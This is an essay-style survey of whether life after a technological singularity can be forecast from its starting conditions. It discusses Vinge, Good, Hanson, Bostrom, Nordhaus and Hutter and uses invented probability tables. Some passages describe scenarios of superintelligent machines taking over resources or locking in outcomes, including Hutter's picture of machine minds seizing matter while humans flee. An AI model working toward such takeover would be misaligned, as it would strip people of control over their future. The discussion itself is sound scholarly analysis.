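# How far life after a technological singularity can be predicted from the conditions in which it begins

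## What a singularity is and what it means to predict past one

A technological singularity is a rapid, irreversible change in the rules by which a civilisation works. Most people who expect one think artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. Machines would take over thinking that only humans have done so far, including the work of inventing better machines, and the economy, the balance of power and the pace of discovery would stop following their old patterns. Much of the debate is about whether and when a singularity will happen. A separate debate is about what anyone can say in advance about life afterwards, and how far the answer depends on who holds power when the change comes, what they want, which technology arrived first and how fast the change happened.

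### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" came to this subject through *John von Neumann*, Ulam's (1958) memorial essay on the Hungarian-American mathematician. Ulam recalls a conversation about how accelerating technology and changes in the way people live gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. Later writers often print the line as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's paraphrase, and it does not mention thinking machines. Ulam also recalls that most of his friend's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but that von Neumann then thought another calamity extremely likely almost at once, and it did not come. Ulam suspected that he took too exclusively rational a view of historical events.

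The statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and thought it more likely than not that the first ultraintelligent machine would exist before the twentieth century ended.

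Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that his own theory of the brain would explain part of its behaviour. But machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He therefore expected to see about one generation of machines ahead. His doubt covered only the engineering of the later machines, not the society around them.

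Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, named the event in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. The passage, reproduced in the entry *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, compares the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which physicists call a singularity. The Long Now Foundation quotes Stephen Hawking's remark that the laws of science and the ability to predict would break down there. Vinge used the comparison to convey the loss of the ability to predict. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium ten years later, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He defined the singularity as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He also said that he would be surprised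 if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

Since then the word has taken on several meanings. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes three: a loose one, for ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences; a strict one, for speed and intelligence that go to infinity; and a moderate one, which he adopts, for Good's intelligence explosion. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky instead sorts the writers into schools, and in the summary on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, two of these schools hold nearly opposite views of foresight. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicts a singularity in 2045 by extending growth curves into the future, while Vinge reasons that you can only predict an agent if you are at least as smart as it is.

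Some definitions of a singularity include unpredictability. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* lists four elements, and the fourth is that the outcomes are practically impossible to foresee. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reasonably objected to such definitions in 1998. If an event counts as a singularity only when nobody can see past it, a successful forecast would merely show that no singularity had happened. Prediction past a singularity would be impossible by definition, whatever the evidence. A definition based on changed rules leaves open whether such prediction is possible.

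### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all mental work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in almost every field. Chalmers roughly defines this gap as at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse.

An intelligence explosion is fast growth in machine intelligence because machines design better machines. Chalmers distinguishes it from a speed explosion, in which the machines become faster without becoming any cleverer. The arithmetic of the speed explosion shows where the mathematical flavour of the word comes from. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the newest computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the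 next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers says that physics rules this out, but he sees no reason to think that human brains are near the physical limit, so the process could go a long way before it stopped.

A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. This route to machine intelligence does not require anyone to understand how intelligence works, because the builders copy the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. An emulation would begin with the person's memories and motives, whereas an AI designed from scratch need not have any human motives.

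The causing technology is the invention that sets off a singularity. AI and brain emulation are both candidates. The transition is the period during which the singularity happens. An era is the stretch of history between one transition and the next, with its own growth rate, institutions and dominant agents.

Starting conditions are the facts in place when the transition happens, such as who holds power, what they value, and how many rivals they have. Vinge thought these conditions mattered. He argued that nobody can prevent the singularity, but that humans start it and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared this to starting an avalanche, which may take only a small nudge, and admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

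In an 1873 essay that Transpolitica quotes, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described "singular points", moments when an influence too small for any finite being to take into account can produce results of the greatest importance. His examples include a spark that lights a forest and a word that starts a war. He also pictured someone on a watershed between two valleys, where an imperceptible deviation determines which valley they go down into. Maxwell wrote that prediction becomes impossible at such a point. Even so, anyone on the ridge can see that there are two valleys and can map both before the descent.

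### What it means to predict

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson wanted Vinge's idea of the singularity to be examined more critically, so he invited 34 people to comment on it (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate on a mailing list followed. The physicist Michael Nielsen was one of the thirteen, and Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished his comment with others in book form, in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*.

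Nielsen interpreted "unknowable" as "unpredictable", and then asked what makes a future predictable. He did not require certainty, since most predictions are far less certain than that the sun will rise tomorrow. On his account, a future is predictable to the degree that we give its possibilities unequal probabilities. For example, nobody could be sure before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would.

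Predictability is therefore a matter of degree, and ruling out outcomes is a form of prediction. Someone who can rule out three of ten possible outcomes has learned something about the future, even if the other seven remain equally likely. Vinge also used terms of degree when he replied to his critics, writing that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

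Nielsen's definition needs two additions to be of much use. First, the list of outcomes has to stay fixed while the evidence comes in. A forecaster who considers only "humans stay in charge" and "humans do not" may find the two equally likely and call the future unpredictable. If she then divides the second outcome into twenty kinds of successor, each with a probability of one fortieth, the probabilities become very unequal although she has learned nothing. Second, the probabilities need some basis, because anybody can write down 90 per cent. Election forecasters can check over many contests whether the events they rated at 90 per cent happened about nine times in ten, but there are too few singularities to check forecasts about them in this way.

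It also matters what the forecast is about. A forecast of the next era may cover any of four subjects:

- Broad features, such as the rate of economic growth, the size of the population and how far civilisation expands into space. These are quantities, so a forecaster can work from past rates and physical limits.
- Institutions: who governs, who owns what, whether there are markets, firms, laws and states. Nielsen was unsure that anyone could say much here, since the twentieth century had shown how hard such forecasts are even within existing societies.
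- Values, meaning what the dominant agents want and what they use their resources for.
- What life feels like to those who live it.

Someone can do well on one of these and badly on another. Finney (1998), writing on the mailing list during the debate, granted that the new minds' mental life might be far beyond human imagination, but he still expected people to draw some simple conclusions about their behavior, much as ants predict a few things about humans. Bostrom made a related point. Someone could know for certain that the rulers of the next era would arrange all matter to produce the greatest possible pleasure, and so know the era's values, but still have no idea what such pleasure was like.

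An analogy in Transpolitica also shows that some aspects of an event can be predictable when others are not. A terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay. Nobody can predict when the bomb will go off, but anyone can predict that the explosion will be devastating and that anguished public discussion will follow. What legislators will then do is again hard to predict. There is likewise no reason to expect a singularity to be wholly predictable or wholly unpredictable.

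### Forecasts that depend on the start

Mitchell Porter, another contributor to Hanson's discussion, proposed a way to organize scenarios about the future. He suggested collecting them all, identifying the assumptions that separate them, and turning each assumption into a question. Each question becomes one axis of a table, so every scenario has a cell, and the empty cells are combinations of answers that nobody has thought through yet.

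A conditional forecast adds numbers to such a table by giving the probability of an outcome if stated starting conditions hold. An example is "There is an 85 per cent chance of era 1 if a single government controls the technology." The forecaster does not have to know whether a single government will control it, just as Maxwell's traveller can describe both valleys without knowing which one he will enter.

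An example with invented numbers shows how much difference the starting condition can make. Suppose there are four equally likely starting conditions. Each leads to its own era with probability 0.85 and to each of the other three eras with probability 0.05.

| Starting condition | Era 1 | Era 2 | Era 3 | Era 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: one government controls the technology | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
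| B: one company controls it | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C: several rivals have it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| D: everyone has it | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Seen from today | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The bottom row follows from the others. Era 1 can come about through condition A, or as one of the less likely results of B, C or D:

0.25 × 0.85 + 3 × 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.2125 + 0.0375 = 0.25

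The sum is the same for every era. By Nielsen's standard the future in this example is completely unpredictable today.

Information theory has a unit for the amount of uncertainty, the bit. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss, which a single yes-or-no question can settle. Four equally likely eras amount to two bits, because two questions settle them: "Is it era 1 or 2?", and then "Is it the lower-numbered one of the pair?" For unequal probabilities the rule is to multiply each probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*), a measure of how surprising that outcome would be, and add up the results. Today's uncertainty is

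4 × 0.25 × log₂(4) = 4 × 0.25 × 2 = 2 bits

Now suppose that the forecaster finds out which starting condition holds. One era has probability 0.85 and three have 0.05, so the uncertainty is

0.85 × log₂(1/0.85) + 3 × 0.05 × log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.20 + 0.65 = 0.85 bits

Knowing the condition removes about 1.15 of the 2 bits of uncertainty and leaves about 0.85. (The match with the probability 0.85 is a coincidence.) It also raises a forecaster's chance of picking the right era from 25 to 85 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the three unlikely eras, each of which would be a considerable surprise.

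An era can be unpredictable now and still be predictable given the conditions in which it begins. If experts spread their guesses evenly over many futures, this shows how uncertain they are now, but not how well they could predict the era if they knew those conditions.

A forecaster can be fairly confident about the starting condition and still be very uncertain about the era that follows. If she gives condition A a probability of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, she arrives at 0.61 for era 1 and 0.13 for each of the rest. That leaves about 1.58 bits of uncertainty about the era, only about a fifth less than if she knew nothing about the starting condition.

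All of this depends on the 0.85s, which are invented, and other tables are possible. If every starting condition led to each of the four eras with probability 0.25, the uncertainty would be 2 bits both before and after the forecaster learned the condition. If every condition led to era 1 with probability 0.85, the uncertainty would be 0.85 bits already today, and knowledge of the condition would add nothing. The dispute about life after a singularity is in large part a dispute about which kind of table is the true one, and about which conditions belong in its left-hand column. There are four main positions:

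1. Nothing can be known beyond the transition, because minds far more capable than human ones will shape what comes after it.
2. The causing technology and ordinary economics allow a forecast, because supply, demand and competition go on working whoever does the thinking.
3. Values and power at the transition decide what follows, because those in control may bring about a lock-in, a moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before.
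4. Competition and physical limits lead to the same era from any start, so that the starting conditions matter little in the long run.

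## The event and the technology that causes it

The four positions are about what follows a singularity, but many writers use the word both for a change in how society works and for the machine they expect to cause it.

Vinge's dates show how easily the singularity is confused with the technology that causes it. Vinge (1993) dated the creation of greater-than-human intelligence to between 2005 and 2030, but Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, recalled the same dates as a forecast of the singularity. The two forecasts are equivalent only if society changes almost as soon as the first superintelligent machine exists, which Vinge thought would probably happen. Some of his critics also expected superintelligent machines but thought society would change much more slowly. If they are right, decades could separate the first such machine from the new era.

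### One event, several possible causes

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) distinguished the event, a transition to creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, from the several developments that could cause it. AI research might succeed, the internet might become alive and intelligent, or networks of very many small computers might do far better than expected. People might also amplify their own intelligence through biology or closer links between brains and computers.

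Hanson makes the same distinction in economic terms in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008). He describes the singularity as an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, and machine intelligence as a technology that could cause it. Most inventions cause no such departure. He says that even fire, writing and computers did not change the basic growth rate of their eras.

Hanson's explanation is that an economy has so many parts that even a spectacular improvement in one does little for the whole. He reckons that nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, would only lower the cost of capital for manufacturing, which makes up less than 10 per cent of the American economy. If this cost fell to zero and the economy kept using everything else in the same proportions, output could rise by about 11 per cent (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11), but only once. Human labour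 accounts for a much larger share, with wages making up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so Hanson looks for the next singularity in machines that can replace people at mental work.

### Bostrom's three claims

In his contribution to Hanson's 1998 discussion, Bostrom identified at least three separate claims in the word "singularity". Verticality is the claim that technology will at some point develop extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that somebody will create minds far beyond the human level. Unpredictability is the claim that nobody can know what the world will be like afterwards, which is much stronger than the claim that nobody knows yet. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings of the term and found that they fell into three main groups, much as Bostrom had said.

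Vinge seemed to believe all three claims. In his reply to Bostrom, he called Verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence, arguing mostly by analogy with the past. Natural selection tests adaptations on living creatures. Humans can test them in their heads, which is thousands of times faster for many problems, and machines could run such tests faster still.

Hanson answered on the mailing list that the dispute was mainly about timing. He thought most people would accept that superhuman AI may well appear if our descendants keep improving their technology for another billion years, but few would accept that it will appear within decades and then transform the world within a few years. Vinge's analogy seemed to him to assume that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved. He saw immediate problems with this assumption if progress means what economists usually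 measure, such as growth in world output. Even if the assumption were true, Vinge would still have to show how much faster progress gets.

Each of the three claims could be true while the others were false. An economic model that Sandberg describes gives Verticality without Superintelligence. In this model, which comes from the economist Michael Kremer, population grows until people have only enough to live on. Better technology therefore means more people, and more people make more inventions. The population *L* grows according to

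d*L*/d*t* = *cL*²

where *c* is a constant. Growing from *L* to 2*L* then takes 1/(2*cL*) years, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is the arithmetic of the speed explosion again, with infinitely many doublings in a finite time, but everyone in the model is an ordinary human being. Real population growth departed from such a curve in the 1970s.

The future can become unpredictable without fast growth or superior minds. Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the 1998 discussion, wrote that most people had already reached the point where they could no longer understand or foresee how the mix of people and machines around them would develop.

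Superintelligence and Verticality could also both be true while Unpredictability was false. Bostrom, for example, expected a superintelligence to colonise space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If even one such forecast is justified, the strong claim that nothing can be known is wrong.

### The technology without the event

Machines can become superintelligent without progress speeding up. Sandberg describes a simple model in which human intelligence stays constant and machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below it. People pay little attention to differences between machines that are all much less intelligent than humans, so for a long time they see hardly any progress. Then the machines pass through the fairly narrow human range, and the change looks sudden even though the rate has not changed.

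In 1998, the philosopher Max More gave the fullest account of how superintelligence could arrive without a singularity. He was sure that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he doubted that much greater intelligence would follow almost automatically, and doubted even more that it would transform the world within days or weeks.

Max More accepted that engineers could speed up a human-level mind. But a very fast mind would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get the cooperation of slower minds. Suppose a research project takes ten months, five for thinking and five for experiments, deliveries and approvals. A machine that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the thinking to less than four hours, but the project would still take about five months, so it would go only about twice as fast.

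Putting discoveries to use would also be slow. A superintelligence would need money and would have to work with companies and institutions at their pace. More pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work around the computers. The speed of change would depend on the number of superintelligences and how far they outperformed people. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", in which progress would accelerate without a sharp break.

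This argument is weakest where it assumes that the machines will keep depending on slow partners. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially need the people left behind. More himself allowed that physical change could be fast if advanced robotics and nanotechnology already existed when the superintelligence arrived. So he and Vinge disagreed more about how long the machines would need human laboratories, suppliers and permissions than about how clever they would be. How long they would need them depends on a starting condition, the state of the world when the machines appear.

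Bostrom expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to bring very fast technological progress by today's standards, but not a singularity. People would need years to design all the complicated machines and medical instruments that nanotechnology made possible. Vinge agreed, and thought that overall progress would level off as tools and design problems became too complex. Bostrom thought a singularity was still possible with superintelligence but no nanotechnology. Although nobody would turn the Earth into a giant computer in a few days, important features of the world could change radically in a very short time.

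Vinge also imagined a future in which hardware keeps improving but changes little else. He proposed, without claiming it was true, that the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add the same small amount to the effectiveness of software. A graph of computer speed alone would show spectacular growth throughout, even though the world still worked by its old rules.

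### The event without the technology

Hanson counts the rise of farming and the rise of industry as singularities because economic growth became many times faster with each. Both changed the rules by which people lived, and neither involved a machine that could think. Hanson admits that economists do not know precisely how and why the Industrial Revolution came about. Historians can therefore recognise a singularity without agreeing on its cause, which would be impossible if the cause were part of the definition.

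Vinge said in his 2005 talk that the closest analogy to his singularity may be the rise of humankind among the animals. That rise did not begin with an invention. Sandberg's list of meanings of "singularity" also includes shifts to a new form of organisation, as when single cells combined into larger organisms, and biologists attribute these shifts to evolution.

The earlier cases help define "rapid". According to Hanson, the change to farming took a few millennia and the change to industry a few centuries. Both took longer than a human life, but much less time than the previous economy took to double in size, which was about 250,000 years for hunting and about 900 years for farming. The world economy now doubles in about 15 years, so by the same standard a singularity today would have to be complete in well under that time. A surge of the kind More expected would count if it changed the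 basic rules within a decade, but not over half a century.

### How anyone would know that it has happened

The essayist Blake Elias doubts that the singularity is a single event. He lists several changes happening at once, from machine minds to growing inequality, and finds no single cause and no moment before which humans controlled everything. Technology may have been beyond human control for a long time. But the Industrial Revolution has no exact date either, and few people deny that it happened. In what Vinge called a soft takeoff, the transition lasts years and people may disagree about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff might take less than 100 hours and have no obvious precursors.

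Elias suggests a useful test, which is to imagine that all humans disappeared. At present, data centres would rust, factories would stop and driverless cars would run out of charge. If technology could carry on and improve without people, an important rule would have changed, regardless of the growth statistics.

Economists prefer a measurable definition. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, a rate that would double the economy in less than four years. He asks why economic growth did not speed up between 1940 and 2014, even though the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year. One reason is that production also needs labour, energy and materials, and people need goods such as food that computation cannot replace.

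Whether cheap computing eventually speeds everything up depends on how easily it can take the place of other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above one, producers replace so much labour with information technology that the technology's share of total costs rises even as its price falls. If it is below one, that share shrinks, and further improvements in computing matter less and less. In Nordhaus's model,

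growth of output = capital's share × growth of effective capital + labour's share × growth of labour

where effective capital counts better machines as more machines. Suppose that effective capital grows by 10 per cent a year and labour does not grow. With a capital share of 0.4, output grows by 4 per cent, and with a share of 0.8 it grows by 8 per cent. But firms make capital out of output, so faster growth of output gives them more capital, which speeds up output again. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth runs off the chart after about 70 years.

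Nordhaus derived five tests for an approaching singularity from the model and added a sixth in case the official statistics miss progress. He then applied them to American data up to about 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between labour and capital above one | About one, too close to tell | Ambiguous |
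| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0 per cent a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information technology's share of all capital rises | Rising, although the share of computers themselves recently fell | Positive |
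| Productivity grows fast in other industries, a trace of unmeasured progress | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The two positive results gave little reason to expect a singularity soon. In the simulation, the acceleration becomes obvious when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If the recent trend continues, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years, and the share of information technology would take more than a century to do so. Nordhaus also found that, across 89 kinds of consumer goods and services since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slows growth slightly.

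The tests can detect a coming change before growth takes off, and anyone can repeat them with new data. Their limits come from the definition. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by less than 5 per cent a year, so the Industrial Revolution was not a singularity by the 20 per cent standard. The tests also cover only economic rules. If a machine took control of every government and output then fell by half, the way civilisation works would have changed completely, but judging by the growth rate would wrongly rule out a singularity.

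A more basic doubt is whether anyone could observe the technology causing a singularity. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagines a society of software minds that design ever better successors. He asks what insiders, the software minds themselves, would notice, and what outsiders, ordinary people watching at normal human speed, would notice.

Hutter first supposes that the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers. At first the outsiders can record events and study them in slow motion, though they fall further and further behind. Later they can measure only rough physical properties. Hutter adds, drawing on information theory, that the insiders have good reasons to compress their data and that perfectly compressed data look just like random noise. He thinks outsiders would eventually see an interesting physical process and no longer connect it with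 intelligence.

The insiders might notice even less. If their minds and their surroundings all speed up equally, the only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. If the extra computing power is used to run more minds instead of faster ones, no individual becomes more intelligent. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might be unobservable.

Hutter's conclusion is about growth in intelligence, which is one possible cause of a singularity. Outsiders could still notice the singularity itself, because they would know they had lost any useful contact with the most active part of their civilisation. It would be even more noticeable if the machines expanded and took over more and more matter. Hutter expects that outsiders would then compete for resources, lose, and probably have no option but to flee. They might never understand what was happening inside the computers,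 but they could hardly doubt that the old rules no longer applied.

### The position in late 2026

Now that very capable AI exists, people can look for the singularity itself. In 1998 Vinge named some symptoms. One was a change in how engineers build very large systems, from exact design towards methods closer to biology, with results that are harder to predict. This has happened, as developers train the largest AI systems on data instead of specifying their behaviour line by line. But this is a change in the technology, and it could appear in full without any change in how society works.

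Vinge's other symptoms come closer to the singularity. The most effective research groups would no longer be crippled by a shortage of scientists and engineers, and there would be lasting unemployment that new kinds of jobs did not offset. Unemployment is a doubtful test, since wages grow explosively along with output in Nordhaus's simulation. The end of the shortage would be easiest to look for inside a company that develops AI. Such a company might report, for example, that AI had not led to a sustained doubling of its research pace.

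The report would count against a singularity, because if AI speeds up its own development, the effect should appear early in a company whose staff can use the newest models for that work. A doubling is also a low threshold compared with Hanson's past singularities, which multiplied growth rates by 60 or more. However, the company would be assessing its own work, and research at 1.8 times the old pace would not count as a doubling. More's argument also suggests that if half of research time goes to experiments and waiting, even a perfect thinking machine cannot quite double the pace. The result could therefore mean either that the models are not good enough yet or that the rest of the research process is too slow. Better models should speed up research more in the first case than in the second.

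Nordhaus's figures end about a decade too early to help here. By the test Elias suggests, technology still depends on people. The most reasonable reading is that a technology that might cause a singularity has arrived, at least in part, but that no singularity has taken place. It is harder to say whether a transition has begun. Hanson calculated that if the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, relative to the growth rates involved, the economy would begin to double every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal fluctuations. Economic statistics that look normal today are therefore weak evidence about the early 2030s.

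### What the technology leaves open

In *Singularity Scenarios*, the futurist Cascio (2009) disagrees with many enthusiasts about both the path to a singularity and what follows it. He expected machine intelligence to be possible but much harder to achieve than they supposed. It might always remain a couple of decades away, like nuclear fusion, while people used by-products of the research to assist their own thinking. Progress since then has made the comparison with fusion look wrong, although many people do use AI as an assistant much as he described.

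His argument about what comes after does not depend on that prediction. He thought the familiar singularity scenario was likely if superhuman AI came from projects that raced to be first and used it with little thought for the consequences. He argued that the same technology could have a different outcome in other circumstances. Vinge worried about a similar race between two states, each taking larger and larger risks as the end approached because it believed the first superintelligence would bring final victory.

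Different technologies may also give different minds the first advantage. In his 2005 talk, Vinge found amplifying human intelligence attractive because researchers could keep up with events and many people could take part. He also reported his friend Mike Gannis's objection that millions of years of violent evolution shaped human brains, whereas machines designed from scratch could be much less destructive. Which would be better depends on which humans are enhanced and what designers build into the machines, so the type of technology alone can't settle the question.

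A forecast that begins with a technology therefore has further steps to go through. Suppose a forecaster is certain that superintelligent AI will exist by some date. She gives it a probability of 0.6 of setting off a singularity, and the remaining 0.4 covers a surge within the present era. She also thinks it equally likely that one government will control the technology and that it will not. With the invented figures used earlier, era 1 has a probability of 0.85 after a singularity in which one government is in control and 0.05 after any other. Its overall probability is

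0.6 × (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.27

If she then learns that one government will control the technology, the figure rises to 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.51. If she learns instead that several rivals will have it, the figure falls to 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, although the technology and its arrival date are the same in both cases.

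## The view that nothing can be known beyond the transition

A conditional forecast needs a probability for each era, given the conditions in which that era begins. On the view that Vinge made famous, nobody can have such probabilities. The next era may well depend on who holds power at the start and what they want, but no human could work out how.

### Vinge's argument

Vinge thought that science fiction writers had noticed the problem early because they try to work out what technology might do. He wrote that their most diligent extrapolations now led to an unknowable future, and that it would arrive soon. Galactic empires might once have seemed to belong to a post-human age, but by 1993 even interplanetary ones did. He described "an opaque wall across the future", and thought that people would understand the beings beyond it about as well as goldfish understand people.

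The reasoning has three steps:

1. Progress comes from minds. Inventions, institutions and plans take the form they do because somebody thought of them.
2. After the transition, the minds that drive progress will be far more capable than human ones.
3. Nobody can predict what a mind will choose without being at least as capable as that mind.

If all this is true, people today cannot foresee the choices that will shape the next era.

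Vinge based the claim about progress on his analogy with evolution, and expected a break as large as the one between humans and the lower animals. He also expected the new minds to differ from ours in kind. They might copy and merge pieces of themselves, and a single self might grow or shrink from one task to the next. He thought even good and evil would stop making sense, because these ideas are based on separate, unchanging minds that can exchange only a little information.

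The claim about prediction rests on a simple proof. If a club chess player could always foresee a grandmaster's next move, he could play those moves himself and would be as good as a grandmaster. He is not that good, so he cannot always foresee them. A message in a mailing-list thread of July 1998, *Re: The Singularity*, quotes the same reasoning about superintelligence, that anyone who could predict it would be as intelligent as it is.

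The proof is sound for exact choices, but it does not cover everything else one might want to know about a mind or its effects. Some on the list wrote as if it did. One of them claimed that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy. Hanson (1998) replied that there is a vast range of predictability between a wind-up toy and something incomprehensible. Because his opponent had made incomprehensibility part of the definition of the new "gods", Hanson also asked why anyone should believe that such beings would ever exist.

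### What goldfish lack

Hanson's main reply to Vinge was that the goldfish comparison assumes minds stand on a single ladder of intelligence, where nobody can understand a creature much higher up. He thought goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between narrow systems and general ones, which can express a wide range of claims and eventually compute a huge range of results. Humans are general systems, so even if the best account of the new minds needs new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us.

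Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, made a similar point with an analogy to computers. An old processor is much slower than a new one, but the more important difference is between any computer and a wristwatch. A newborn superhuman mind might find every theorem we know obvious and go well beyond them, but a broad-minded human with enough time and desire to learn could perhaps still follow its reasoning.

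One comparison in the July 1998 thread presents the difficulty as one of time. An old processor tries to break codes that a much newer one generates and changes every day. It would still break a code, but the code might have changed by then. Nielsen (1998) pointed out that no ordinary computer that fits into our universe could simulate even a modest quantum computer, but he agreed with Hanson that this was not the kind of incomprehensibility at issue. People can explain how a quantum computer works without being able to calculate what a particular one will do.

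Hanson refuted the claim that people would be "permanently clueless" after a singularity, but that claim concerns what they could understand afterwards. He did not show that they could work out the important ideas in advance, and he allowed that the most competitive new minds might require concepts nobody has yet developed. The physicists of 1890 could have learned quantum mechanics, as their successors did, but there was nobody to teach it to them, so they could not foresee the devices that depend on it. A forecaster before a singularity is in the same position, because she may be able to understand the new minds' ideas but needs them before those minds exist.

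Finney's point about ants concerns prediction. Insects probably do not understand anything, so he asked whether their built-in model of the world works when they meet humans. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and since some people try to catch butterflies, its model succeeds at its own level of detail. Lice and cockroaches have done very well living among humans. Finney's example shows that a crude model of a superior mind can be accurate, but not that humans' model of superintelligence is accurate. Natural selection had a long time to fit insects to a world with large animals, whereas humans have no such experience of superintelligence.

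Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's picture more plausible. Perhaps only a small part of a superhuman mind would be aware of itself, and this part might not be much deeper than a human being. It would base its decisions on an enormous amount of unconscious work, so it would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition.

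In a post in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Sullivan says that companies already work like this. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet a human chief executive makes decisions that draw on everything the company's employees know. Outsiders might be in much the same position with Vinge's superhuman as they are with companies. They can be fairly sure that a company will try to sell its next airliner, even though they cannot predict the design.

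### Yudkowsky's argument from defaults

Yudkowsky, then still a teenager, argued for unknowability in his 1998 comment without relying on a comparison between minds. When people imagine life after a singularity, they take the world they know and change a few things in it. They fill in the rest with default assumptions, which come from what they have seen so far. Yudkowsky traced these defaults back to evolution, the physics of everyday objects, and game theory, which is the mathematics of how agents choose when the result also depends on the choices of others. He thought that none of the three would survive:

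- Superintelligent designers would overrule whatever evolution had produced.
- Everyday physics is a wasteful use of matter. A flying basketball follows a path that a simple calculation could give, and uses an astronomical number of particles to do so. A superintelligence would turn those particles into computers and simulate the ball.
- Game theory needs several agents, conflicting goals and limited resources, and there might be none of these.

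He therefore proposed accepting an argument about life after a singularity only if someone could program it into an AI that starts as a blank slate, with no human assumptions. He answered the question of what such life would be like with "Mu", a word from Zen Buddhism used to reject a question.

The test is useful because it identifies forecasts that assume superintelligences will have human habits. Someone who expects them to be jealous or to want children has to explain why a blank-slate AI would. But some forecasts pass the test. The basketball argument relies on the laws of quantum physics, so it works only if at least these laws still hold. Yudkowsky's doubts about game theory are questions about starting conditions. If there are several agents who want different things and cannot all have them, game theory applies to them whatever they are made of. Bostrom wrote in the same discussion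 that economic rationality should make some of the behaviour of independent competing agents predictable. The writer Damien Broderick thought that perhaps no lessons of history would be useful after the transition except the rules of game theory and the laws of physics.

Yudkowsky did not keep to his own conclusion either. In the same comment he predicted that human civilisation would not survive and that the new minds would be better than humans at working out what is good and achieving it. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) then went through reasons why superintelligences might leave humanity alone and rated the probability of each. He thought it moderately probable that they would find a way out of our universe and leave the world untouched. He gave a low probability to a pact among superintelligences to reserve a tiny part of their resources for the species that created them.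 By Nielsen's definition these are predictions, because they give some possibilities more probability than others, but they may not be good ones. Yudkowsky called them educated guesses.

### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky later gave up the idea that greater intelligence brings better values, and came to think that the outcome depends on the first superintelligence's goals. He also stopped treating the future as unknowable. When he and Hanson debated the future of AI online in late 2008, both argued for definite expectations. One of the main questions was whether generally intelligent machines would be able to improve their own capabilities.

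By then he was using chess to explain how someone can know the result of a process without knowing its steps. An amateur watching a grandmaster play a beginner can predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move.

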